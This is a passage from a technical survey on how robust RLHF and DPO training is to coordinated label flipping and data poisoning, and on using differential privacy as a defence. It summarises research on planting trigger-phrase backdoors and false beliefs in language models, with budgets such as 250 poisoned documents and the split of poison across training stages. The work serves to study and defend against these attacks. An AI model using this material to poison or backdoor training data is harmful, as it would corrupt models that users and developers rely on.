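where t is a small number that depends on the labels. There is one minimum near w = −1 and another near w = 1. Training that starts at 0 moves towards −1 if t is positive and towards 1 if t is negative. When the other labels nearly cancel out, a single label can decide the sign of t and move the result by about 2, however large the dataset is.

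*Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima* (2017) proves that, for every dataset size, there are two datasets differing in one example that can lead gradient descent to models whose losses on some example differ by at least 1/2. This happens from a range of starting points. Stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights on randomly chosen examples, was stable in the same setting, but whether it is stable more generally was still an open problem.

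Learned features break another step of the proof. In log-linear DPO, where the features are fixed, flipping a given label always shifts the gradient by the same vector. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves that this vector is β times the difference between the two answers' feature vectors. In a network, the gradient of the log-ratio of the two answers' probabilities replaces that difference and depends on the current weights, so a flip that has little effect early in training could have a large one later.

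The order of the data also matters, which it wouldn't if training reached the exact minimum of its loss. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) resumed the pretraining of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. (Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, mostly from the web.) They mixed in examples that taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. When they packed more of these examples into each poisoned batch, the model had to see more of them before it learned the behaviour. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data.

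Feedback on one prompt changes a language model's answers to other prompts. This also happens in a linear reward model, but there the overlap between two answers' feature vectors stays fixed, so engineers can calculate it in advance. In a neural network the overlap changes during training, so nobody can list beforehand which prompts a comparison will affect.

### Why the bounds grow with the number of steps

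Some stability theorems do cover non-convex training. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, compare two runs of stochastic gradient descent on n examples. The runs start from the same weights and pick examples in the same random order, but one example differs between their datasets. At each step of size a, one of two things happens to the distance between the runs' weights:

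- With probability 1/n, the step uses the example that differs. If no gradient is longer than L, this adds at most 2aL to the distance.
- Otherwise both runs use the same example, but from different weights, so their gradients differ. If the gradient changes by at most h per unit of distance, the step multiplies the distance by at most 1 + ah.

If the loss is convex and the steps are small enough, a step on a shared example can't increase the distance, so the expected distance after T steps is at most 2aLT/n. A strongly convex loss does better still, because shared steps shrink the distance and it stays below a fixed limit however long training runs. Without convexity, the factor 1 + ah can apply at every step, and adding up the contributions gives

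(2L / (hn)) · ((1 + ah)^T − 1)

With n = 100,000, L = 1, h = 1 and a = 0.01, one changed example gives these limits:

| Steps | Distance if the loss is convex, at most | Distance if it isn't, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00002 | 0.00003 |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.42 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 8,800 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | a number with over 400 digits |

Smaller steps slow this growth. Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, explain that the product of all the factors grows roughly like the exponential of h times the sum of the step sizes. To limit this growth, the usual proofs require the step size to shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t counts the steps so far. Engineers rarely use that schedule because it slows training. In a test, an image classifier trained faster and reached better accuracy with steps that shrank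 as 1/√t. Ma and colleagues prove a bound for the 1/√t schedule, but only for two-class classifiers in which the direction of the weights alone determines the prediction.

Hardt and colleagues also use the fact that a run usually takes a long time to reach the one changed example, by which point the steps are small. A coordinated group weakens this argument. If the group flips 100 of 100,000 labels, a run that picks examples at random reaches the first flipped label after about 1,000 steps on average.

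These calculations assume that every shared step stretches the distance as far as it can. Real training may stretch it far less, so a vacuous bound isn't evidence that a model is unstable.

### One user's feedback

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, simulated a malicious user with ordinary access to a chat service. The user could write prompts and mark answers with a thumbs up or down, but couldn't write the answers or touch the training system. In the main experiments, they used KTO to train Zephyr-7B-beta, an open 7-billion-parameter model. Of the 2,000 training examples, 200 came from the malicious user and the rest from a public dataset of ordinary feedback.

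In one experiment, the user rewarded a false claim about an invented animal. Before training, the model chose the false claim in 5% of two-option questions. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or 65% with prompts that included the question itself. Scores on a short test of general abilities stayed at about 60%, so that test wouldn't have revealed the change.

The results were much weaker when the model had to write its own answer:

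| What the user rewarded | Chosen in multiple-choice tests | Produced in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| False claim about an invented animal | 51% to 65% (5% before) | Mostly unchanged |
| False financial news | 81% (34% before) | Mostly unchanged |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |
| False claim about an invented animal, trained with DPO | 11% | 5% |

For the animal and the financial news, the model kept giving its original answers in tests with up to 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples among 10,000, 16% of its answers contained the false content. Hillel and colleagues call the effects under DPO and KTO comparable, but the 11% for DPO is far below the 51% for KTO. They also don't make clear whether 11% is the rate itself or the increase from the original model.

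They suggest that insecure code spread more easily because the model could already write it and training only had to make it more likely to do so. The formula for the best policy is consistent with this, since a reward change multiplies an answer's odds. Multiplying the odds by 10 raises an answer's probability from 20% to 71%, but from one in 10,000 to only about one in 1,000.

When the researchers wrote the poisoned training examples directly, the model gave the false content in 97% of multiple-choice tests and 93% of open-ended answers. Preference training can therefore teach a new claim, but what the model learned from the user's contrived prompts seems mostly not to have transferred to ordinary questions.

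*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap between the answers models prefer and the answers they write. In 10% of the DPO pairs, the answer labelled as better contained negative remarks about AI. After training, Pythia-2.8B preferred that answer in 98.7% of those pairs and Qwen2.5-7B in 99.6%. On new prompts about AI, however, Pythia made such remarks in only 30% of its answers and Qwen in 7%, compared with 1% before training.

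One likely reason is that DPO's loss depends on the ratio between two answers' probabilities, not on how likely either is. Suppose the favoured answer stays at one in a million while the rejected one falls from one in 100,000 to one in 10 million. The favoured answer is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, but the model still almost never writes it. A company that tests only pairwise choices could therefore greatly overestimate the change in what users see.

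The user in *LLM Hypnosis* supplied a tenth of the data, which is a lot for one person. With a cap of 20 examples per account, the user would have needed ten accounts to supply 200.

### Poisoning more than one stage

Attacks on different training stages can reinforce each other, which matters because companies might check each stage separately. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model learned first from written examples (supervised fine-tuning) and then from comparisons, through either DPO or a reward model and PPO. The poisoned data taught the model to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger phrase, a hidden behaviour known as a backdoor.

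Poisoning 2% of the 4,500 refusal examples in the first stage, or 90 examples, produced harmful answers to over 90% of the prompts with the trigger. Clean preference training then reduced that rate to nearly zero. But the backdoor could come back if the comparisons contained poison too. These are the results for the smallest model after DPO:

| Refusal examples poisoned | DPO pairs poisoned | Harmful answers when the trigger is present |
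|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that splitting a fixed budget across stages works better than concentrating it. The table only modestly supports this. The gap between 92.8% and 100% is small, and the percentages can't be meaningfully added because they refer to different datasets. The last row shows that a bad split does worse than poisoning DPO alone.

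The interaction was much stronger with PPO. Poisoning either the first stage or 5% of the reward model's comparisons had almost no effect by itself. Poisoning both succeeded in the larger models but not in the smallest. A clean DPO stage between the two largely suppressed the first-stage backdoor, and the poisoned reward model couldn't revive it.

Testing one stage at a time can underestimate a pipeline's gain. For example, if a and b both start at 0, changing either one alone has no effect on a × b, but changing both does. Separate tests that start from clean data would therefore put the gain at zero. A valid Lipschitz constant covers the combined change because it must hold for every pair of inputs.

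### How many examples an attacker needs

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many comparisons an attacker must add to make training produce a policy of the attacker's choice. It assumes that the attacker knows everything about the pipeline and can construct any pair of answers needed, that rewards are linear in fixed features, and that policies are log-linear.

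Let v be the reward weights that make the target policy optimal, and Λ the penalty on the total loss, which corresponds to nλ in the earlier notation. For RLHF with n existing comparisons, the smallest successful attack needs at most about

(Λ‖v‖² + 2n‖v‖) / 0.278

added comparisons. In the running example Λ is 1,000. If v has length 1, about 3,600 comparisons are enough when there is no other data. With 100,000 existing comparisons the formula gives about 720,000, seven times the original dataset.

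The formula is an upper bound, so an attacker might succeed with fewer comparisons than it gives. It therefore does not show that the attacker's requirement grows in proportion to the dataset, which is how Yang and colleagues describe the result. For DPO, Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which includes subtracting n. With the same penalty and a target at distance 1 from the reference model's weights, this bound is roughly 3,600 − 100,000. Because that is negative, the theorem does not rule out an attack that needs only a handful of comparisons.

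They also find that DPO becomes less susceptible than RLHF as the target moves further from the reference model. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, however, DPO was more susceptible, and poisoning 2% of its pairs was enough without any contribution from the first stage. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the theorem concerns a complete target policy under linear models, while the experiments concern one triggered behaviour in a network.

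If the attacker can only flip existing labels, Yang and colleagues give a lower bound that holds for log-linear DPO. Let g be the gradient of the total loss on honest data, measured at the attacker's target weights. It shows how hard the honest data pulls the weights away from the target. Each flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β, and the flips together must cancel g. The attacker therefore needs at least

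‖g‖ / (2β)

flips. If β = 0.1 and g has length 20, that is 100 flips, as many as five raters with 20 comparisons each can make.

Deciding whether any set of flips reaches a given target is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for every case. This offers little protection in practice because an attacker can settle for an approximate result, and Yang and colleagues provide a fast greedy method that provably finds the right flips when the comparisons' feature differences overlap little.

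### Removing the most influential comparisons

Yang and colleagues built their robust version of DPO on the fixed gradient shift in log-linear models, which lets engineers calculate before training how much each label could matter. Each comparison's score is β times the length of its feature difference, regardless of which answer won. Trim-K removes the K comparisons with the highest scores and Soft-Trim-K gives them less weight, but neither is designed to identify false labels.

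The guarantee for Trim-K is based on the sum of two errors in the gradient. Deleting honest comparisons causes an error of at most 4βK/N, where N is the number of comparisons. False labels that survive cause an error of at most Kδ/(N − K), where δ is the highest remaining score. Dividing the sum by the curvature of the loss bounds the change in the weights, and half the square of that change bounds the KL divergence between the policies. The proof assumes that training stays in a region where the loss is strongly convex, so the bound holds at every step.

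In the worst case, this guarantee is no better than the one for plain DPO. Without a defence, K flips shift the gradient by at most the sum of the K highest scores divided by N. The formula for Trim-K includes that quantity as one of its terms, so Trim-K's limit on the shift can't be lower. Trimming helps only if deleting honest comparisons does less damage than the formula allows. Yang and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't rank the methods.

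The defence was tested on 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, using log-linear policies over fixed text features, with 30% of the labels flipped. Results were measured as KL divergence from a policy trained on clean labels, so lower is better. When the flips hit the highest-scoring comparisons, plain DPO ended at 0.155, Trim-K at 0.018 and Soft-Trim-K at 0.064. The defence fits this attack best because Trim-K deletes the comparisons that the attacker flipped.

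The gains were far smaller when the greedy method chose the flips to reach a target policy. All the methods included a quadratic penalty here. DPO ended at 0.1296, and the two defences lowered that by 9.3% and 4.9%.

The guarantee holds only if K is at least the true number of flips, but a larger K discards more honest data. In tests on three datasets, the penalised defences beat plain DPO when 20% to 30% of the labels were false. With fewer false labels, the defence could do more harm than the attack. The five raters in the running example control only 0.1% of the labels, so trimming might hurt a company more than those raters could. Yang and colleagues have run preliminary experiments with small nonlinear policies, but they have not yet extended the guarantee beyond log-linear models.

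### Count against fraction

The bound on the reward model, 2k/(nλ), depends on the fraction of flipped labels, k/n. If real models behaved that way, five raters would matter less as a company collected more data.

For some behaviours, the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 such documents, the attack worked at every size, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. With 100 documents, it didn't work. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned documents also mattered most when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

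Pretraining helps an attacker in ways that preference training doesn't. The attacker writes the whole document, and training directly raises the probability of that text. A rater only judges answers that the model produced, and the reference model limits the resulting change. But later training can weaken what a model learned in pretraining, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors survive realistic later stages.

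*LLM Hypnosis* found a similar pattern with user feedback. For false financial news, 200 poisoned examples among 2,000 raised the multiple-choice rate from 34% to 81%. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 clean ones, the rate was 73%. The poisoned share fell from 10% to 1%, but the effect shrank only from 47 percentage points to 39. Under a cap of 20 examples per rater, five raters could supply those 100 examples.

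The number of poisoned examples can also be a misleading guide to their effect. In the supervised experiments in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, 100 varied poisoned examples among 10,000 taught a model to label at least 99% of new texts about AI as negative. When the attacker instead made 200 examples by repeating or paraphrasing 50 originals, the rate stayed below 8%. The paper suggests that these examples covered too narrow a range of content.

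For overall quality, the natural measure of corruption is the fraction of data corrupted. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) reports experiments that corrupted a share ε of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. The damage was roughly proportional to εᵃ, where a was not a whole number and varied with model size and training time. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan prove that a smooth loss with a well-defined minimum would normally give a = 2, in which case small shares do very little harm. In their simplified model of training with rare but informative examples, a can fall below 1, which makes the curve infinitely steep at ε = 0, so no finite Lipschitz constant exists.

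*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested whether poisoning could shift a model's opinions, instead of planting triggers. The poison consisted of posts favouring one of two entities, added to public discussions. In a model with 65 million parameters, poisoning 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of the text raised the preference for the favoured entity by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points. Each tenfold increase in poisoned text roughly doubled or tripled the effect, so the effect per post shrank as more were added. After supervised fine-tuning, about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model, and less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

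The amount of honest data opposing a change probably determines whether the count or the fraction of flipped comparisons matters. Suppose 73% of 99,900 comparisons favour formal answers. Reversing that majority takes about 23,000 flips, and twice as many if the dataset doubles. On a rare prompt with 100 comparisons that all favour A, about 50 flips are enough, however many comparisons the company collects on other subjects. The lower bound of ‖g‖/(2β) flips follows the same pattern, because g grows only with honest comparisons that oppose the attacker's target. Hillel and colleagues similarly suggest that their result arises because most clean feedback is unrelated to the false claim and so can't cancel it.

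A trigger phrase that no honest rater uses is the extreme case, since no honest data opposes it. A company whose dataset grows from 100,000 comparisons to 10 million therefore can't assume that five raters matter a hundred times less. They may for common behaviours, but for rare ones a claim should include how many comparisons the group controls and how many honest comparisons bear on the same behaviour.

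## Differential privacy as a limit on coordinated groups

The stability bounds for whole networks grow too fast with the number of training steps to be useful. Differential privacy (DP) offers a proof that covers whole networks if the company adds randomness to training. The proof limits how much a group can change the probability that training produces a given kind of model.

### Epsilon and delta

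Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M(D) be the model that a randomised training procedure M produces from D. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

For example, S might be all the models that usually recommend vinegar for descaling a kettle. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) specifies that the probabilities come only from the randomness in the procedure. The inequality therefore holds for any dataset, including one an attacker has chosen.

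At ε = 0.01, changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 1.01, and at ε = 1 by at most about 2.7. The term δ allows for rare failures of this bound. The definition can therefore be met with a small δ even if a company draws one of its 100,000 comparisons at random and lets it alone determine the model. Changing a record matters only if that record is drawn, so this procedure satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00001.

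Researchers developed differential privacy to protect people's data. It guarantees that training produces nearly the same distribution of models whether a rater chose A or B, so nobody can work out the choice by studying the model. The same guarantee means the choice has little effect on which model training produces. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes how researchers used this limit on influence as a defence against poisoning.

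The proof doesn't need a convex loss because it only has to limit a record's effect at the point where the randomness enters. By the post-processing property, anything computed afterwards satisfies the same inequality, provided no later step uses the original records. In the earlier example of a loss with two minimums, a single label could decide which one training reached. DP leaves both minimums in place, but one label can change the probability of reaching either by a factor of at most e^ε (plus δ). The same bound applies to the jump that occurs when a policy always picks the highest-reward answer.

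### Three ways to add the randomness

**Noise scaled to sensitivity.** The sensitivity s of a computed quantity is the most that one record can change it. The company can add Laplace noise z, which has a probability density proportional to exp(−ε|z|/s). Shifting the quantity by up to s then changes the density of the noisy result at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, which is the guarantee with δ = 0.

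A majority vote among 1,001 raters had a gain of 1,001 because one vote could flip the result. Switching one vote changes the count for A by 1, so at ε = 0.01 the noise added to the count has a typical size of 100 votes. A now wins with probability 50.25% with 501 votes and 49.75% with 500, so one vote barely changes the probability. However, A wins only 82% of the time with a clear majority of 601 votes.

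The penalised reward model also has a known sensitivity. With n = 100,000 and λ = 0.01, one flipped label moves the weights by at most 0.002. With 1,000 features, a standard form of noise typically moves each reward by about 0.06 at ε = 1, and by about 6 at ε = 0.01. A 73% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 1, so noise of about 6 would hide it.

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) enforces a sensitivity bound rather than deriving one from a proof that assumes convexity. At each step, it computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch, shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, sums the results and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation proportional to C. The shortening ensures that no example contributes more than C to the sum, whatever the network's architecture. The total ε and δ depend on the noise, the batch size and the number of steps.

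According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, poisoned examples tend to produce gradients that are longer than those from clean examples and point in different directions. Clipping reduces the difference in length, and noise obscures the difference in direction. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) builds this kind of protection into AdamW, a common optimiser for language models, and applies it to both RLHF and DPO.

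Random label flipping keeps each label with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and flips it otherwise. These two probabilities differ by a factor of exactly e^ε, so the guarantee holds with δ = 0. At ε = 1 a label stays the same 73% of the time, and at ε = 0.1 only 52.5%. Training can then use any network and any number of passes without weakening the guarantee, because it uses only the randomized labels.

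*KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) studies a fourth source of randomness, which comes from the KL penalty. The optimal policy draws each answer with probability proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), which privacy researchers call the exponential mechanism. In the penalised linear model at β = 1, one flipped label changes any answer's probability by a factor of at most e^0.004. However, this limit applies to a single answer, and the limits for 1,000 answers add up to ε = 4. The guarantee also requires a proven limit on the reward change, so it again depends on the convexity assumption.

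### From one record to a group

Changing k records amounts to k single changes in a row. With δ = 0, each one multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε, so together they multiply it by at most

e^(kε)

This property is called group privacy. In the running example, five raters flip 20 labels each, so k = 100. At ε = 0.01, the limit is a factor of e^1, or about 2.7. If training on the original labels had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous model, the group could raise that chance to at most about 2.7 in a million. More likely outcomes have less protection, since a 27% chance could still become 73%.

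At ε = 1, the limit for the same group is e^100, a 44-digit number, which is vacuous. An ε that seems strict for one person's privacy can therefore offer no proven protection against a small group. For habits that thousands of raters share, such as favouring long answers, even ε = 0.01 gives no useful guarantee.

The formula contains the number of changed records but not their share of the data. A company that collects ten times as many comparisons therefore doesn't reduce the limit on the group's influence unless it also lowers ε. The extra data does make the same noise less harmful to the honest signal.

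With δ above zero, each change multiplies the previous probability by e^ε and then adds δ. After k changes the added part is

δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

For ε = 0.01 and k = 100, the added part is 171δ, or 0.0017 at the common choice of δ = 0.00001. The probability of the one-in-a-million outcome could then rise to about 1,700 in a million, so δ matters far more than ε for rare harms. To keep the added part below one in a million, δ would have to be under 6 in a billion.

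Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, use this argument in reverse to find the minimum number of records an attacker must change. The attacker tries to reduce a cost, such as the distance between the trained model and a target model. When δ = 0, dividing the expected cost by τ requires changing at least (ln τ)/ε records. For a tenfold reduction, that is at least 231 records at ε = 0.01 and at least 3 at ε = 1. No number of changes can bring the expected cost to zero when δ = 0, but the theorem does not rule this out when δ > 0.

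Ma and colleagues also attacked two kinds of differentially private learner. The attacks worked when they poisoned enough examples, but did less damage than the theory allows. Either DP protects better than the bound guarantees, or better attacks exist. So a vacuous e^(kε) bound doesn't show that the noise has no effect.

For the penalised linear model, the plain sensitivity bound is more useful than DP. It limits the reward change from the same 100 flips to 0.2 and requires no noise. DP is worth using mainly when training updates the whole network and no such bound exists.

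### Protecting a rater, not a comparison

A guarantee of ε = 0.01 per comparison weakens to ε = 0.2 for a rater who submits 20 comparisons. To guarantee a given ε for the whole rater, the pipeline must either divide that ε among the rater's labels or scale the noise to everything the rater submitted.

Zhang and colleagues show that random flipping works poorly when each rater makes many comparisons. The privacy budget ε is split across a rater's m comparisons, so each label gets only ε/m. For a rater with ε = 8 and 50 comparisons, that is 0.16, and a label keeps its original value only 54% of the time. With a fixed number of raters, the paper's error bound for flipping grows with √m, so collecting four times as many comparisons from each rater doubles the bound.

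AUP-RLHF averages each rater's gradients before adding noise. Averages over many comparisons vary less, so honest raters' averages tend to lie close together. At each step, the method checks that most of the averages are close together, removes outliers and adds noise in proportion to the remaining spread. Its error bound falls as each rater contributes more comparisons.

When the total number of comparisons is fixed, a low cap on comparisons per rater still helps. In one test at ε = 3, increasing the number per rater from 5 to 50 raised the noise from 0.139 to 0.461, because each batch had fewer raters.

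Removing outliers can exclude minorities. AUP-RLHF always drops a rater whose average gradient is close to those of fewer than half the raters in the batch. The 50 wheelchair users who mark down travel advice with stairs could be dropped just for agreeing with one another and disagreeing with everyone else.

### When an adversary corrupts private labels

Group privacy limits how often a bad outcome can occur, but not how good the typical model is. Zhou and colleagues bound the latter, measured by the average true reward lost compared with the best policy, for their worst-case adversary who controls a fraction α of the labels. For RLHF with linear rewards and labels that are flipped at random after the corruption, the loss is at most a constant times

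(1/(γξ)) · (α + c(ε) · √(ln(1/p)/n)), where c(ε) = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1)

Here n is the number of comparisons, p is the chance that the bound fails, and ξ measures how well the comparisons cover the features. With d features, ξ is at most 1/d. The second term shrinks as n grows. The first doesn't contain n, so a company can't remove that error by collecting more data with the same corrupted share.

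The factor 1/γ comes from the flat ends of the logistic curve, which also left the plain Bradley-Terry fit without a Lipschitz bound. If the reward weights have length at most B,

1/γ = 2 + e^B + e^(−B)

This factor grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards, from about 5 at B = 1 to 150 at B = 5 and 22,000 at B = 10. Zhou and colleagues note that nearly all theoretical work on RLHF contains the same factor.

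Five raters with 20 comparisons each control a share α = 0.001 of the comparisons. With that α, B = 5 and ten features, the constants in the proof make the first term of the bound at least 6. Rewards lie between −5 and 5, so no policy can lose more than 10, and the bound guarantees little in the running example even without privacy noise.

If the corruption comes after the random flips, α becomes c(ε) · α, where c(ε) is 2.2 at ε = 1 and 20 at ε = 0.1. As in the earlier example with a flip rate of 1/4, this happens because correcting for the flips multiplies the effect of labels corrupted after the flips by c(ε), while it only restores the effect of labels corrupted before them.

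This affects where the company should do the flipping. In local privacy, each rater's own device flips the labels before sending them, so raters needn't trust the company. But a dishonest rater can bypass the flip and send any label. At ε = 0.1, each label switched this way has the effect of about 20 ordinary ones, so five raters with 100 labels between them have the influence of 2,000. The group privacy limit doesn't cover these labels, because they never went through the randomisation. If the company flips the labels on its own servers, raters can only corrupt them before the flip.

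Zhou and colleagues also tested the order on GPT2-large, a small language model, using 1,697 synthetic comparisons about financial advice and α = 0.1. At ε = 0.5, the trained model beat its starting point in 64.4% of comparisons when corruption came first and in 58.6% when it came second. At ε = 1, the figures were 69.6% and 65.4%, a difference smaller than the roughly 5-point spread between runs. The experiment corrupted labels at random, so it did not test a determined attacker.

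The result doesn't depend on linear rewards. *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the logarithmic loss in a variant of DPO with a squared error, so no single wrong label can contribute more than 1 to the loss. It proves the same kind of separation for much more general policies. When the company instead holds the raw data and adds the randomness during training, the errors from privacy and corruption add up.

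*Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2025) improves this method's dependence on corruption from √α to α. At α = 0.001, that reduces the term from 0.032 to 0.001, ignoring constants. But the paper assumes that the adversary can corrupt only a random subset of labels, so the result doesn't cover raters who pick the comparisons where a flip does the most damage.

### Private training of language models

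*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that DP-SGD suits preference training poorly. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained using DPO with DP-SGD at ε = 16, it predicted raters' choices on new pairs with 55% accuracy, compared with 64% without privacy. Its loss hardly moved, and training took six times as long. DP-SGD performs poorly here partly because it adds noise to every one of the model's 3 billion parameters.

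PrivDPO adds randomness in one direction only. For a given pair of answers, flipping the label changes DPO's gradient along a single line, even when the model is a neural network. Suppose the correct label gives a step of ψ along that line, where ψ is between 0 and 1, and the opposite label gives ψ − 1. At ε = 1, PrivDPO takes a step of ψ + 0.58 with probability 73% and ψ − 1.58 with probability 27%, so the average step is ψ. These are the same steps produced by flipping labels at random and correcting for the known flip rate, which Zhou and colleagues analyse. PrivDPO's advantage over plain flipping comes from this correction.

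PrivDPO's accuracy on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was 63.6% at ε = 1 and 59.4% at ε = 0.5, compared with 64.8% for ordinary DPO. At ε = 0.5, a GPT-4.1 judge preferred PrivDPO's answers to ordinary DPO's in 40% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. PrivDPO also worked on a 32-billion-parameter model, with almost no extra training time.

Engineers often prepare the reference model by training it on the preferred answers, which uses every label without privacy protection. A company could easily miss this gap. Jiang and colleagues close it in PrivDPO by training the reference model equally on both answers in each pair. All their runs make a single pass over the data. PrivDPO draws new randomness each time it uses a label, so three passes at ε = 0.5 would give ε = 1.5. Randomizing each label once and storing the result would avoid this increase.

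*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) describes PPKL-RLHF, a method that trains a reward model on randomly flipped labels and then trains a cautious policy. Its win rate was 53.0% at ε = 0.1 and 60.7% at ε = 2, while ordinary DPO reached 70.4%. Gemma-2-2B, trained to write summaries with AUP-RLHF, the method that protects whole raters, had a win rate against its starting model of 39% at ε = 3 and 63% at ε = 8.

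To compare these systems, suppose a company wants no group to multiply the probability of a bad outcome by more than 10. The largest group for which a system can guarantee this has (ln 10)/ε members, rounded down. For the two methods with δ above zero, the added term would weaken the guarantee.

| Method | ε | What counts as one change | Result (without privacy) | Largest group held to a factor of 10 |
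|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPKL-RLHF | 0.1 | One label | 53.0% win rate (70.4%) | 23 labels |
| PrivDPO | 0.5 | One label | 59.4% accuracy (64.8%) | 4 labels |
| PrivDPO | 1 | One label | 63.6% accuracy (64.8%) | 2 labels |
| PPKL-RLHF | 2 | One label | 60.7% win rate (70.4%) | 1 label |
| AUP-RLHF | 3 | All of one rater's labels | 39% win rate | None; one rater has a factor of 20 |
| AUP-RLHF | 8 | All of one rater's labels | 63% win rate | None; one rater has a factor of 2,981 |
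| DP-SGD | 16 | One whole comparison | 55% accuracy (64%) | None; one comparison has a factor of 8.9 million |

Only the first row covers even one rater with 20 comparisons, and that model barely improved. None of them covers five.

Limiting five such raters to a factor of 10 requires ε = 0.023 per comparison. With random flipping, c(ε) is then 87, and the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of c(ε). On a question that divides raters evenly, 100,000 flipped labels would carry about as much information as 13 unflipped ones. A company that holds the raw labels and needs only one count can get a much more accurate result by adding Laplace noise to that count, which would typically change it by about 43 votes out of 100,000. Nobody has yet achieved anything comparable for a large language model.

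A guarantee for labels also doesn't cover anyone who can submit new prompts or answers. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds that much of it protects only labels and treats the text as public. The malicious user in *LLM Hypnosis* wrote the prompts, so protecting labels alone wouldn't have covered that attack. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) protects the prompt, both answers and the label by generating an artificial dataset from the real one. The company can train any number of models on the artificial data without weakening the privacy guarantee, because this training is post-processing.

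### Which model the company ships

The inequality covers all the models that training could have produced, but the company ships only one of them. In the procedure that lets one random comparison determine the model, a group with 100 comparisons takes complete control one time in 1,000, even though the guarantee holds. A small ε makes this outcome unlikely but doesn't limit the damage when it happens.

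The guarantee also requires that the attacker not know the outcome of the random draws. Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the full dataset and the training method, but not the noise. Software usually generates noise from a starting number called a seed, and Jiang and colleagues fixed theirs at 0 in their main experiments. If a company did that in production, an insider could calculate in advance which labels would flip. Training several models and shipping the best one also weakens the guarantee, because each run uses the data again, and so does choosing between them.

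Noise affects small groups far more than large ones. Suppose the company counts votes on each prompt with Laplace noise at ε = 0.01. On a question with 99,900 votes, a 73% majority wins practically every time. On a rare prompt where all 20 raters sincerely choose A, A wins only 55% of the time. At ε = 0.1, A would win 82% of the time, but changing a hundred labels could then multiply the probability of an outcome by 22,000.

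### Less reason to lie

DP also weakens the motive for manipulation. McSherry and Talwar's *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007) points out that people with little effect on an outcome have little to gain by lying about their preferences. The University of Pennsylvania lecture notes *Differential Privacy in Game Theory and Mechanism Design* (2014) give a one-line proof. If a rater's benefit from the outcome is never negative and δ = 0, the expected benefit of an honest report is at least e^(−ε) times that of any lie. At ε = 0.01, a lie can raise the expected benefit by at most about 1%.

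Unlike strategyproofness, which can leave one rater with a large influence, DP weakens the incentive to lie by limiting that influence.

McSherry and Talwar stress that the result extends to groups, but the guarantee weakens as e^(kε) when a group changes k labels. A group that changes 100 labels at ε = 0.01 could still raise its expected benefit by a factor of 2.7. Differential privacy is useful in pipelines because the guarantee survives when mechanisms are combined. According to *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013), participants still have little to gain by lying when two private mechanisms are used together, which may not be true of two strategyproof ones.

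*Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (2011) reports an argument by Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz that approximate truthfulness may not be good enough. If no report can change the outcome much, an honest report has little advantage over any other. A rater who is paid per comparison saves time by clicking at random, and at ε = 0.01 gives up at most about 1% of the benefit the model would have brought. The company would still need to give raters another reason to read the answers, such as by checking a sample of their work before paying them.

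## Repeated training, where the model shapes its next feedback

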